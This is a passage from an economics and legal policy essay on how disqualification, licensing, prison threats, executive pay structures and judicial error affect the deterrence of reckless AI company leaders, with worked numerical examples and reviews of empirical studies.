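Penalties short of prison give a legislature more options at the lower end of the scale of punishment. A court can bar someone from running a company, for up to 15 years in Britain. A regulator can suspend or revoke a license. The reasoning for using fines before prison also favors disqualification, because the public loses only the person's work as an executive.

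Disqualification could be a serious threat to a founder. Someone who would pay $20 million a year to stay in charge would consider a ten-year ban as bad as losing $135 million, or about three years in prison. A ban adds almost nothing to a life sentence, since a person serving life can't run a company anyway.

A license suspension is easy to adjust to the offence. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, a one-month suspension costs about $1.7 billion and a one-day suspension about $55 million. Nobody receives that money, and customers lose the service, so a fine of the same size is better unless the model is dangerous enough to justify stopping it. Dissolving the company should be reserved for the worst offences. If a legislature also used it for lesser breaches, the firm's owners, like Stigler's thief, would face no greater penalty for going further.

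These sanctions can prevent harm even if they deter nobody, because they remove a dangerous person from a position of power. Economists call this *incapacitation*. Polinsky and Shavell explain that if incapacitation were the only purpose of prison, the state should hold a person for as long as the harm they would do outside exceeds the cost of holding them. The length of the sentence would then not depend on the chance of catching offenders, although it does when the purpose is deterrence.

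An executive whose recklessness raised the annual chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000 would do an expected $500 million of harm a year. That is ten times the $50 million that a year in prison would cost the executive, and the state's costs are tiny in comparison. But a ban from the industry would remove most of that danger far more cheaply. Prison would be necessary only if the executive was likely to evade the ban, perhaps by running a company through someone else.

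Incapacitation matters most when fines can't match the harm. *Deterred or Detained?*, which models deterrence and incapacitation together, concludes that removing offenders brings no benefit if fines can be as large as necessary, because only people who gain more than the harm they do would still offend.

Removing an executive achieves little if the board appoints someone just as reckless. Suspending the company's license stops the work whoever is in charge. It also avoids a problem with imprisoning people to incapacitate them, which is that the same reasoning would justify locking up a dangerous person who had not yet broken any law. Few people would accept that, but regulators routinely refuse licenses to applicants who have committed no crime.

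### When no court would survive

No one could imprison an executive for causing human extinction, because the executive would be dead and no courts would remain. Several leaders of AI companies have said publicly that they take this risk seriously. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent. Amodei told an Axios summit in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

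All four have continued to build more capable systems. If a substantial chance of dying along with everyone they know doesn't stop them, prison seems unlikely to, since most people would rather go to prison than die.

One reply is that a leader may not believe in the danger, or may think that it comes from other companies' systems. Someone who puts the chance that their own model will kill everyone at one in a million has almost no reason to stop, however much they fear death. But they would have just as little reason to fear a prison sentence that followed only a catastrophe. This is a reason to punish a dangerous act before any harm happens, so that the leader needs to believe only that inspectors would catch the violation. The offence should also depend on a plain fact, such as whether the company trained a model above a certain size without a license. If guilt depended on whether the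 model was dangerous, a leader who thought it safe would expect an acquittal.

Competition is a better reason to think prison could deter leaders even though the fear of death has not. Suppose a leader puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent if every developer continues and 19 percent if only their own company stops. The leader considers death as bad as losing $1 billion and about twice as bad as 20 years in prison. The lower risk of death would make stopping worth $10 million to the leader. If continuing carried a 50 percent chance of a 20-year sentence, stopping would also avoid an expected loss of $234 million.

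Prison is the stronger threat in this example, even though death is worse, because a leader who stops removes the risk of prison but still faces most of the risk of death. A law that applied to every developer would also make stopping less futile, because rivals would face the same threat. It would do less to slow a race with companies in other countries unless their governments adopted similar laws.

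Timing adds to the difference. If the leader expects extinction in ten years and a trial in two, a 10 percent annual discount rate reduces the weight of death to 39 percent of its full value and the weight of prison to 83 percent.

All of this depends on the state catching the offence before the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, noted that dangerous acts are sometimes easier to detect than the damage they do. Inspectors may find it easier to check an oil shipper's tanks than to discover a leak at sea. The reverse can also be true, since police catch a driver who crashes more readily than one who only speeds. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data center, which is hard to hide, but an executive's decision to ignore a warning may leave little trace.

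The threat of prison might still not deter a leader who thinks humanity's best hope is for their own company to build the technology first. Someone who accepts a 20 percent chance of everyone's death for that reason may also accept a 50 percent chance of prison. The state would then have to remove that leader or shut down the training run.

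## Prison risk against the equity gains of AI leaders

The leaders of the big AI developers have very different amounts of money at stake in their companies, so the threat of the same prison term may deter one leader but have little effect on another.

### What the leaders own

Elon Musk has by far the most equity of any AI leader. He disclosed in an August regulatory filing that he held 48.4 percent of SpaceX, which owns his AI company. Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, reports that he also controls more than 82 percent of the votes. The stake includes about 1.3 billion restricted shares and options on another 350 million. Musk has said that many of his shares vest only if SpaceX does extraordinarily well. Without the restricted shares and options, the stake would be worth about $674 billion at the same share price.

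Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta and has a fortune of more than $200 billion (Witman, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg’s fortune tops $200 billion*). He controls 61 percent of the votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). In 2015, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99 percent of their shares during their lifetimes. Their charitable organization is a company, not a foundation, so it can also invest in businesses and pay for policy advocacy.

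Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimates that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 1.4 percent of the company. At the closing price on November 23, each stake was worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the company's listing documents describe the pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

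Sam Altman said in an interview that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a fortune of $25.5 billion, according to *Chi è Greg Brockman* (Park, 2026). Two people who help run the same company can therefore have very different financial reasons to take a risk.

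Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab, while Hassabis chairs it and is chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). There seems to be no reliable public figure for Hassabis's Alphabet stock, but even $1 billion of it would be less than 0.1 percent of the company.

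### How bad prison would have to be

The figures from here on extend the running example. They are a new calculation, not results from any study.

Suppose again that the leader of the $100 billion firm owns 2 percent of it. The precaution costs this leader $40 million but cuts the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, which saves an average of $10 million on the stock. The leader's net cost is therefore $30 million.

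If courts convicted the leader after 30 percent of catastrophes, the precaution would also lower the chance of prison by 0.15 percentage points. For that to be worth $30 million, the leader would have to consider prison as bad as losing $20 billion. If courts convicted only leaders who had skipped the precaution, buying it would remove the whole 0.3 percent chance of prison, and the leader would only have to consider prison as bad as losing $10 billion.

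A 20-year sentence falls far short of either figure. An executive who would pay $50 million to avoid a year in prison would consider it at most as bad as losing $1 billion, or $468 million with a discount rate of 10 percent.

A leader with a stake of 0.1 percent would pay only $2 million toward the precaution and save $500,000 on the stock. Prison would then need to be as bad as losing $1 billion, which is about as bad as a 20-year sentence could be for this executive. A leader with no stake loses nothing by being careful, so almost any threat would be enough. On these figures, prison deters hired managers much better than it deters founders, although founders usually have more control.

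### When an extra dollar matters less

The $20 billion figure assumes that every dollar matters equally to the leader, which is a reasonable simplification for small sums but not for a fortune. Losing $1 million would change the life of someone who has $2 million, but a billionaire might not notice it.

Economists often use *logarithmic utility* instead, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Going from $1 million to $2 million is then as valuable as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Suppose the leader also has $200 million outside the firm, which a catastrophe would leave untouched. In millions of dollars, the leader buys the precaution when

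0.995 ln(2,160) + 0.005[ln(200) − 0.3D] > 0.99 ln(2,200) + 0.01[ln(200) − 0.3D]

The left side is the leader's average well-being with the precaution, and the right side is the average without it. D is the harm prison does to the leader, measured on the same scale. The inequality holds when D is more than about 4.18, so prison must feel worse than a roughly 65-fold fall in wealth.

The leader has only $200 million left after a catastrophe, so a 65-fold fall would leave about $3 million. Most people would probably rather be free with $3 million than spend 20 years in prison with $200 million waiting for them. The threat of prison now looks like it could work, although it looked hopeless when every dollar counted equally.

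The answer changes again if each doubling of wealth adds only half as much well-being as the one before. The leader then takes the precaution without any threat of prison, because the prospect of falling from $2.2 billion to $200 million is frightening enough.

| How much extra money matters to the leader | What prison must be as bad as |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | Losing $20 billion |
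| Every doubling of wealth adds the same | Falling from $200 million to about $3 million |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | Nothing, because the fear of losing the stock is enough |

The firm, the precaution and the odds of conviction are the same in all three rows. In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), Raj Chetty inferred the curve's shape from how people's working hours respond to their wages. His central estimate was close to the logarithmic case, and his upper limit was about the curve in the last row. But he studied ordinary workers, and founders who keep nearly everything they own in one risky company may be unusually willing to take risks.

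Polinsky and Shavell's 1984 article assumed that a year in prison is worse for rich people because they give up more income. A leader whose company has just collapsed may not have much income left to give up. But with logarithmic utility, a person with ten times the wealth would pay ten times as much to avoid the same sentence, regardless of income. If the leader's stake and savings were both ten times as large, prison would still only have to feel as bad as a 65-fold fall in wealth. If every dollar counted equally, the necessary threat would grow from $20 billion to $200 billion.

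### The same test at today's companies

SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic are each worth far more than $400 billion, so their owners would gain from a $2 billion precaution even without a threat of prison. A harder case is a delay that would cost the company $20 billion and lower the risk of the $5 trillion catastrophe by the same half a percentage point. Society would still be $5 billion better off on average. The table again assumes that every dollar counts equally, that courts convict after 30 percent of catastrophes, and that a catastrophe makes the company's shares worthless.

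| Leader | Share of the $20 billion cost | Average loss of stock avoided | What prison must be as bad as losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (48.4 percent) | $9.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| Zuckerberg (about 13 percent) | $2.6 billion | $1 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| An Anthropic founder (about 1.4 percent) | $280 million | $105 million | $117 billion |
| Altman (almost nothing) | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

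In the first three rows, prison would have to be several times worse than losing the leader's entire fortune. But an Anthropic founder with logarithmic utility and $200 million in other assets would accept the delay even without the threat of prison, because a catastrophe would cut their wealth about a hundredfold.

Selling shares weakens that fear. If the founder sold half of the stock for cash, a catastrophe would take only about half of the founder's wealth, and prison would have to feel as bad as an eightfold fall in wealth. The founders could not sell immediately after the company listed on the stock market in November. Canelakes reports that they have to wait up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180. Such waiting periods protect the share price, but they also keep the founders exposed to a disaster for a little longer.

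If the 2 percent owner in the running example planned to donate 80 percent of the stock and did not care what happened to it afterwards, the effective stake would be 0.4 percent, and the necessary threat would fall from $20 billion to $4 billion. But donors usually do care. A second billion may add almost nothing to a founder's comfort but still pay for twice as many vaccines, so someone who thinks mainly of donations may value every dollar nearly equally. The money lost to delay would then matter more, and the fear of ruin would deter less. However, a donor who wants to help strangers should also count the harm a catastrophe would do to them, which is much larger than any donation the precaution would prevent.

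### What the sums leave out

Leaders decide whether to take a precaution based on the risk they perceive. Suppose the 2 percent owner thinks the precaution lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the true figure. The owner would then expect it to save only $1 million of stock and to reduce the chance of prison by only 0.015 percentage points. If the owner values every dollar equally, prison would have to be as bad as losing $260 billion, instead of $20 billion, for the owner to take the precaution.

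Chief executives often overrate their own companies. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified executives at large American companies who kept stock options long after it made sense to cash them in. They took this as a sign of excessive faith in the company, and found that these executives had 65 percent higher odds of buying another company. The study concerns takeovers rather than safety, but someone who has bet a fortune on their own judgment is also likely to consider their product safer than outsiders do.

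Money may not be what a leader wants most. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". Dina reports that he also spoke of having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and of leaving a mark. The last row of the table does not count these motives. Suppose a leader with no stock values running the leading AI company as much as $1 billion, and a precaution brings a 1 percent chance of losing the lead. Caution then costs this leader $10 million and saves $5 million by making a ruinous catastrophe less likely. For caution to be worthwhile, prison would have to be as bad as losing $3.3 billion, which is far more than "almost any threat". Leaders who care about their place in history may also dread the disgrace of a conviction more than other people do, which would make a given sentence a stronger deterrent.

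Altman said that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price even if the price fell a lot. If that commitment is sincere, its effect on safety still depends on what the company's leaders think the mission requires. A leader who thinks it requires caution will accept a lower share price, but one who thinks it requires developing advanced AI before competitors may resist a delay that shareholders would accept.

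Competition can make caution more expensive for every kind of leader. Much of the $20 billion cost of the delay might be business lost to competitors who did not wait. If the law made every developer wait, the delay might cost Anthropic only $5 billion. A founder's share of that cost would be $70 million, less than the $105 million of expected losses the delay would avoid. The founder would not need the threat of prison to accept the delay, though the law would still need some penalty for companies that broke the rule.

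### Does pay change how executives take risks?

If equity were the main obstacle to caution, changing how executives are paid should change how much risk they take. Shareholders usually already set pay differently for the riskiest jobs, so a simple comparison between companies is weak evidence of whether pay affects risk-taking.

Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend avoided much of this problem in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017). An option lets an executive buy stock at a fixed price, so it gains value when the stock rises, but its value can't fall below zero however far the stock falls. Some companies set their option grants several years at a time, and the grants then jump when a new plan begins, regardless of how the business is doing that year. Shue and Townsend found that a 10 percent increase in new options made the company's stock 2.8 to 4.2 percent more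 volatile, largely because the company borrowed more.

*CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) is closer to the problem of catastrophic harm. It studied companies that suddenly faced the risk of large future claims because their workers used a chemical the government had newly identified as a carcinogen. Boards responded by tying managers' wealth less closely to the share price. Managers whose pay gave them less to gain from large swings in that price borrowed less, saved more cash and cut research spending. These steps help a company survive a lawsuit but do not prevent the cancers.

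Other evidence is less encouraging for reformers. In 2005, a new accounting rule made stock options less attractive to American companies by requiring them to count the cost of options against profits. Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu, in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (2012), found that companies cut their use of options sharply but found little sign that they then took fewer risks. This result may differ from Shue and Townsend's because of what companies gave their managers in place of options, or because it is hard to separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed that year.

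Economists also disagree about whether pay contributed to the banking crisis of 2008. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank chiefs did not sell their shares before the crash and lost heavily. Banks whose chiefs had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better than others, and perhaps worse. These results suggest that the chiefs misjudged the danger. But in *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both findings can be true, because an executive can lose a fortune on paper and still be rich, like the leader with $200 million outside the firm.

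The most direct evidence about personal exposure comes from nineteenth-century New England. Bank managers there could be personally liable when their banks failed, and new laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors. The laws covered only later marriages, so two bankers in the same town could have different amounts to lose. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021) that banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich. These were small banks whose managers could foresee a bad loan, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. But the study is good evidence that managers are more careful when they can lose their own wealth if the company fails.

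### Making the gain less tempting

A legislature could therefore try to change what leaders gain from taking risks instead of increasing the punishment they face. One method is a *clawback*, which takes back pay that an executive has already received. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to recover certain bonuses from the previous three years if they have to correct their accounts. The rule would not apply after an AI disaster if the company's accounts were accurate.

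A wider clawback would work in the running example only if each extra dollar matters less to the leader as their wealth grows. If every dollar counted equally, the state would have to be certain of recovering $6 billion after a catastrophe, but the leader has only $200 million outside the firm. With logarithmic utility, a clawback that was certain to take $143 million of that money would make the leader buy the precaution without any threat of prison. But recovery would never be certain, because the leader could spend the money first, give it to relatives or move it abroad.

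Deferred pay avoids the trouble of collection, because the executive doesn't receive the money until the risk has had time to become apparent. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), warn that a moderate delay can make bankers more careful but a very long one backfires. Bankers value a bonus less when they have to wait for it, so the bank may decide to pay for less care. This is a smaller problem for founders, who already own their stock and need no bonus to want it to rise. A law could stop them from selling most of it for several years. A contract can also restrict a founder's sales, as Meta's agreement with Zuckerberg does by limiting how he may dispose of a new class of stock (Meta, 2026).

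If every dollar counts equally to a leader whose wealth is all in stock, deferral does not reduce the leader's share of the cost of precautions, but replacing some of the stock with debt does. Suppose the leader in the running example swapped half of the $2 billion of stock for a promise of $1 billion in ten years, payable only if the firm survives. Spending $2 billion on safety would lower the value of the remaining stock by $20 million and leave the promised payment unchanged, while a catastrophe would still wipe out the whole $2 billion. Prison would then have to be as bad as losing $6.7 billion, a third of the original figure. If three-quarters of the stock became debt, the precaution would cost the leader $10 million and save $10 million, so no threat of prison would be necessary.

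Having the leader hold company debt is the most promising remedy for a leader with a large stake, because it works however much the leader fears ruin. The debt must rank behind the victims' claims, or the leader could collect money that would otherwise compensate them. The law would also have to stop the leader from insuring or selling the debt. Musk's restricted shares have nearly the opposite effect. They vest only after extraordinary success and are worth little if SpaceX merely survives, so they give him a reason to take large gambles.

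Many executives already have some pay of this kind, mostly as pensions that they could lose in a bankruptcy. American companies first had to disclose these sums in detail in 2007. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (2011) that when the disclosures showed a chief executive had a large pension or a lot of deferred pay, the company's bonds rose, its shares fell, and both became less volatile. Investors evidently expected such executives to run their companies more cautiously. The total value of shares and bonds also fell, so investors thought some of the caution would be wasteful.

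The fall in share prices also suggests why companies won't adopt this kind of pay voluntarily. Shareholders who don't bear all the losses from a catastrophe have no reason to want a leader who acts as if they did, and at SpaceX and Meta the founder can outvote everyone else. A legislature would have to require this kind of pay. Even then, it wouldn't deter a leader like Altman, who has almost no stock to convert. To deter someone who mainly values the job, the law has to threaten removal or prison.

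## Legal error and too much caution

The threat of prison makes leaders careful only if courts can tell careful leaders from careless ones. Courts will sometimes get this wrong, and leaders who expect mistakes may take excessive precautions or leave the field. The fifth premise in the argument for prison is that the gain in safety outweighs these mistakes and side effects.

### How mistakes weaken the threat

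A court can acquit someone who was careless (a *mistaken acquittal*) or convict someone who was careful (a *mistaken conviction*). Mistaken acquittals weaken deterrence. In 1986, the economist Ivan Png pointed out that mistaken convictions weaken it too, because people gain less by obeying the law if they may go to prison anyway. Polinsky and Shavell (1989) also analysed the choice of whether to obey the law, in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*.

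Polinsky and Shavell combined the two mistakes in a formula in their 2005 survey. Suppose that the state investigates a person with probability p, and that a conviction is as bad as losing f. Courts acquit a share εA of the people who broke the law and convict a share εC of those who obeyed it. Someone who breaks the law gains g but faces an average penalty of p(1 − εA)f. Someone who obeys it still faces an average penalty of pεCf. Breaking the law therefore pays when

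g > (1 − εA − εC)pf

Suppose an executive considers prison as bad as losing $1 billion and has a 50 percent chance of facing trial, whether guilty or innocent. If courts never made mistakes, obeying the law would reduce the executive's expected loss by $500 million. If courts acquit 30 percent of the guilty and convict 10 percent of the innocent, obeying the law reduces it by only $300 million, from $350 million to $50 million.

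The formula changes if prosecutors act only after a catastrophe, because care then also makes a trial less likely. In the running example, an executive who skips the precaution has a 1 percent chance of a trial and a 70 percent chance of losing it, which costs $7 million on average. One who takes the precaution has a 0.5 percent chance of a trial and a 10 percent chance of losing it, which costs $500,000 on average. Care is worth the difference, $6.5 million, to the executive. If courts couldn't tell careful executives from careless ones and convicted 70 percent of those tried, care would still be worth $3.5 million.

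The standard theory predicts that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals reduce deterrence equally, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014) argue in *In dubio pro reo* that wrongful convictions reduce it more, because people feel losses more strongly than gains and give small probabilities too much weight.

Spending more on better investigations can reduce both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and each reduction strengthens deterrence. A stricter standard of proof protects more innocent people but also frees more guilty ones.

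Polinsky and Shavell recognised in their 1993 article that legal errors also weaken the case for punishing careless employees, because a court has to judge how careful each person was. In their main example, an employee needs a $2,000 incentive to take care. The fear of losing wages provides only $970, so the threat of prison has to provide the other $1,030. A one-year sentence that the employee considers as bad as losing $50,000 is enough if courts judge care correctly. If they acquit half of the careless employees and convict a fifth of the careful ones, the threat provides only $900, and the employee stops taking care.

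### When nobody knows how much care is enough

The formula treats care as a choice between obeying the law and breaking it. But most safety work is a matter of degree, and the law often requires "reasonable" care without specifying how much. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that a vague standard can lead people to take too little care or too much, even if courts are equally likely to demand too little or too much.

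Suppose a firm can spend $100 million, $200 million or $300 million on testing, which leaves a 5.4, 4 or 3.4 percent chance of an accident, respectively. An accident would do $10 billion of harm, which the firm could pay for. Spending $200 million is best for society. If courts mostly agree about what is reasonable, the firm has a 95 percent chance of losing in court after spending $100 million, 50 percent after spending $200 million and 5 percent after spending $300 million. If courts vary widely, those chances are 52, 50 and 48 percent.

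| Spending on testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's average cost if courts mostly agree | Firm's average cost if courts vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $540 million | $640 million | $613 million | $381 million |
| $200 million | $400 million | $600 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| $300 million | $340 million | $640 million | $317 million | $463 million |

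When courts mostly agree, the firm spends $300 million. The last $100 million prevents only $60 million of harm, but it nearly guarantees that the firm will win in court. When courts vary widely, the firm spends only $100 million. Another $100 million would prevent $140 million of harm, but the firm expects to pay for only about half of that, and the money would barely improve its chances in court.

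Posner's formula for damages, D = L/p, would double the damages here, because the chance of punishment at the best level of care is 50 percent. If courts vary widely, doubling the damages makes the firm spend $200 million. But if courts mostly agree, doubling makes the firm prefer spending $300 million even more strongly, and courts would have to halve the damages to bring spending down to $200 million. Calfee and Craswell therefore warned that the best multiplier may be less than one. Raising or lowering the official standard of care can also help.

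*Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a review of the research, concludes that people will usually take too much care unless court decisions vary a great deal. But this assumes that a firm must pay for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady argued that courts often make firms pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented.

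Kahan gives the example of a cricket ground where the best fence height is ten feet but courts mistakenly require eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries that the extra foot would have prevented. Because ten feet is the best height, those injuries cost less than the extra foot of fence, so the owner has no reason to build higher. On this view, uncertainty can only lead to too little care. Schwartz finds Kahan and Grady persuasive in principle but suspects that courts often make defendants pay for all the harm when they can't tell which part proper care would have prevented. Schwartz found no good evidence of how often courts make these mistakes or how much they change behavior.

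Courts have decided few cases about the safety of frontier AI, so their views of reasonable care probably still vary widely. This suggests that developers will take too little care for now, and too much once industry practice settles.

The threat of prison adds to the pressure to take too much care, because even a short sentence ends a career. If courts charge only for the extra harm, damages for falling slightly short of the required care can be close to zero, but the consequences of a conviction can't be scaled down that far. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt reduces this pressure, since juries should convict only people who fell clearly short.

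Executives also pay for most of their precautions with other people's money. The careful executive in the running example still faces an average loss of $500,000 from the risk of a mistaken conviction. An executive who owned 2 percent of the firm would let it spend up to $25 million to remove that risk, and one who owned 0.1 percent would let it spend up to $500 million. Society might gain a great deal if the money made a catastrophe less likely, but it would lose nearly all of the money if it went on reports that only impressed juries.

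### Who would leave the field

Taking the job also costs a careful executive that $500,000. The figure reflects a 0.5 percent chance that a catastrophe happens despite proper care and a 10 percent chance of a mistaken conviction if one does, so one careful executive in 2,000 would go to prison.

Few people would leave over a risk of that size. The payment needed to offset it is small compared with a chief executive's pay and trivial compared with a founder's stake. An independent director earns much less but would also accept less money for the risk of prison. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13.7 million. At that rate, a director who dreaded prison as much as death would want about $6,850 to take the risk.

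The expected harm to an innocent executive is much larger if prosecutors don't have to wait for a catastrophe. An executive with a 50 percent chance of being tried for carelessness, and a 10 percent chance of being mistakenly convicted if tried, has a 5 percent chance of going to prison despite having done nothing wrong. That risk is as bad as losing $50 million, a hundred times as much as before. Punishing the dangerous act makes prison a far stronger deterrent, but it also makes every judicial mistake far more harmful.

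Courts would have to convict no more than one innocent executive in a thousand to bring the cost back to $500,000. They might achieve that when the offense is a plain fact, such as training without a license, but they could hardly do so if they had to decide whether the testing had been reasonable.

People with good offers elsewhere would leave first, along with those who take the danger seriously. If prosecutors act only after a catastrophe, an executive who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million expects to lose only $100 instead of $500,000. The threat would therefore tend to drive out worried leaders and keep overconfident ones.

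Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that more legal uncertainty may only slightly change how much care a company takes, while directly reducing its expected earnings. This would explain why large companies sometimes accept stricter rules as long as they are clear. AI company leaders might also prefer a strict but simple licensing law to a vague duty of care that they could go to prison for breaching.

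Some departures could be good for society, because a fault-based rule does little to limit a dangerous activity itself. Polinsky and Shavell note in their survey that only a high enough chance of mistaken conviction reverses this. In the running example, $25 billion of expected harm remains after the precaution, so a $500,000 burden on the chief executive would do very little to discourage the activity. The greater worry is that a more reckless person would take the job.

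### Harsh sentences and reluctant juries

Longer sentences can fail to make up for mistaken acquittals, as Andreoni (1991) explains in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. If juries must have no reasonable doubt before they convict, they will want stronger evidence when the penalty is heavier, so a harsher law leads to fewer convictions. Maximum penalties for every offence may then encourage crime.

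A juror who thinks that wrongly imprisoning someone for 5 years is 4 times as bad as freeing a guilty person should convict when at least 80 percent sure of guilt. If the sentence is 20 years and the juror thinks a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as freeing a guilty person, the juror should be at least 95 percent sure before convicting.

Suppose juries would convict 60 percent of careless executives if the sentence were 5 years, but only 25 percent if it were 20. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example with a 10 percent discount rate, 5 years in prison is as bad for an executive as losing $208 million, and 20 years is as bad as losing $468 million. A careless executive who goes to trial then faces an expected loss equivalent to $125 million under the 5-year sentence and $117 million under the 20-year one. The shorter sentence deters slightly more and costs much less.

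Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) provide the best evidence in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, which studies trials at London's Old Bailey court from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different crimes at different times, so they could compare verdicts for crimes that still carried it with verdicts for crimes that no longer did. The American Revolution also suddenly stopped England from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, and courts used prison instead.

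Abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The halt to penal transportation raised it by about 5 points. Conviction rates stayed higher long after both changes, so juries were not just reacting to the news.

The smaller effect is probably the better guide to AI, since the choice is between longer and shorter prison terms, not between prison and hanging. A drop from 60 to 55 percent would not cancel out a sentence that deters more than twice as much. American jurors today also don't usually learn what sentence a defendant faces, though they might well have heard about a law that threatened AI leaders with 20 years in prison.

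After a catastrophe, jurors might be too willing to convict. Acquitting a guilty executive seems much worse when thousands of people have died, so jurors may accept weaker evidence. Andreoni's problem is more likely to arise when prosecutors charge someone with building a forbidden system that has hurt nobody.

### When nobody can prove the cause

In civil cases, courts usually make a defendant pay if it more likely than not caused the harm. In *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, Shavell (1985) showed that this threshold can distort behavior when the cause is uncertain. For example, a cancer might have come from smoking, medical x-rays or a chemical plant.

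Suppose ten attacks each do $1 billion of harm, and one company's AI model was responsible for four of them, but nobody can tell which four. The company is 40 percent likely to have caused each attack. If it is liable only for attacks it is more than 50 percent likely to have caused, it pays nothing. If it had caused six, it would pay for all ten. Making it pay in proportion to the probability would cost it $400 million per attack in the first case and $600 million in the second, so its total payment would equal the harm it caused.

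Prison sentences are much harder to make proportional to the probability of guilt. Even if a chief executive considered every year in prison equally bad, a 40 percent chance of guilt would reduce a 20-year sentence to 8 years, and the court would be imprisoning someone who was probably innocent. If the executive discounted future years at 10 percent, the matching sentence would be only about 4.4 years, because the early years would count most. Siegel and Strulovici note that criminal cases traditionally end in acquittal or conviction, and that any remaining doubt officially has no effect on the sentence.

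Teichman (2018) argues that legislatures have created special offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter punishments, in effect reducing sentences for people whose guilt is less certain. An AI law could do the same by creating a lesser offence of releasing a model without the required tests. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the missing tests caused a disaster.

It would otherwise be very hard to convict an AI executive when a user commits the crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that helping someone commit a crime is generally an offence only if the helper meant the crime to succeed. In 2014, federal prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. They did win convictions against executives of Backpage, a website whose staff had edited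 prostitution advertisements to hide what they were selling. A general-purpose chatbot is much more like a delivery service than Backpage.

Several models may also contribute to one disaster. One company's agent might find a security flaw, another's might write the code to exploit it, and a third's might choose the target. A civil court could divide the damages among the three companies, but a criminal court would have to decide whether any one executive's carelessness had caused the result, and each executive could blame the other two.

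Behaviour that nobody foresaw is even harder to punish. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people, although prosecutors argued that the company had known about the defect. Japanese courts also acquitted the executives charged over the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

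A California case suggests that prosecutors would need evidence of ignored warnings. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She ignored repeated warnings to muzzle and train them, and they killed a neighbor. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. Just Security suggests that an AI developer who similarly ignored specific, credible warnings of serious harm might face charges, but it considers the current risk of prosecution low.

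Under existing law, careless AI executives are much more likely to escape punishment than careful ones are to go to prison. The risk of mistaken convictions is therefore a weak objection to prosecuting executives under those laws, but a much stronger objection to a new offence that would not require prosecutors to prove intent or a clear cause.

### How much proof, and how much delay

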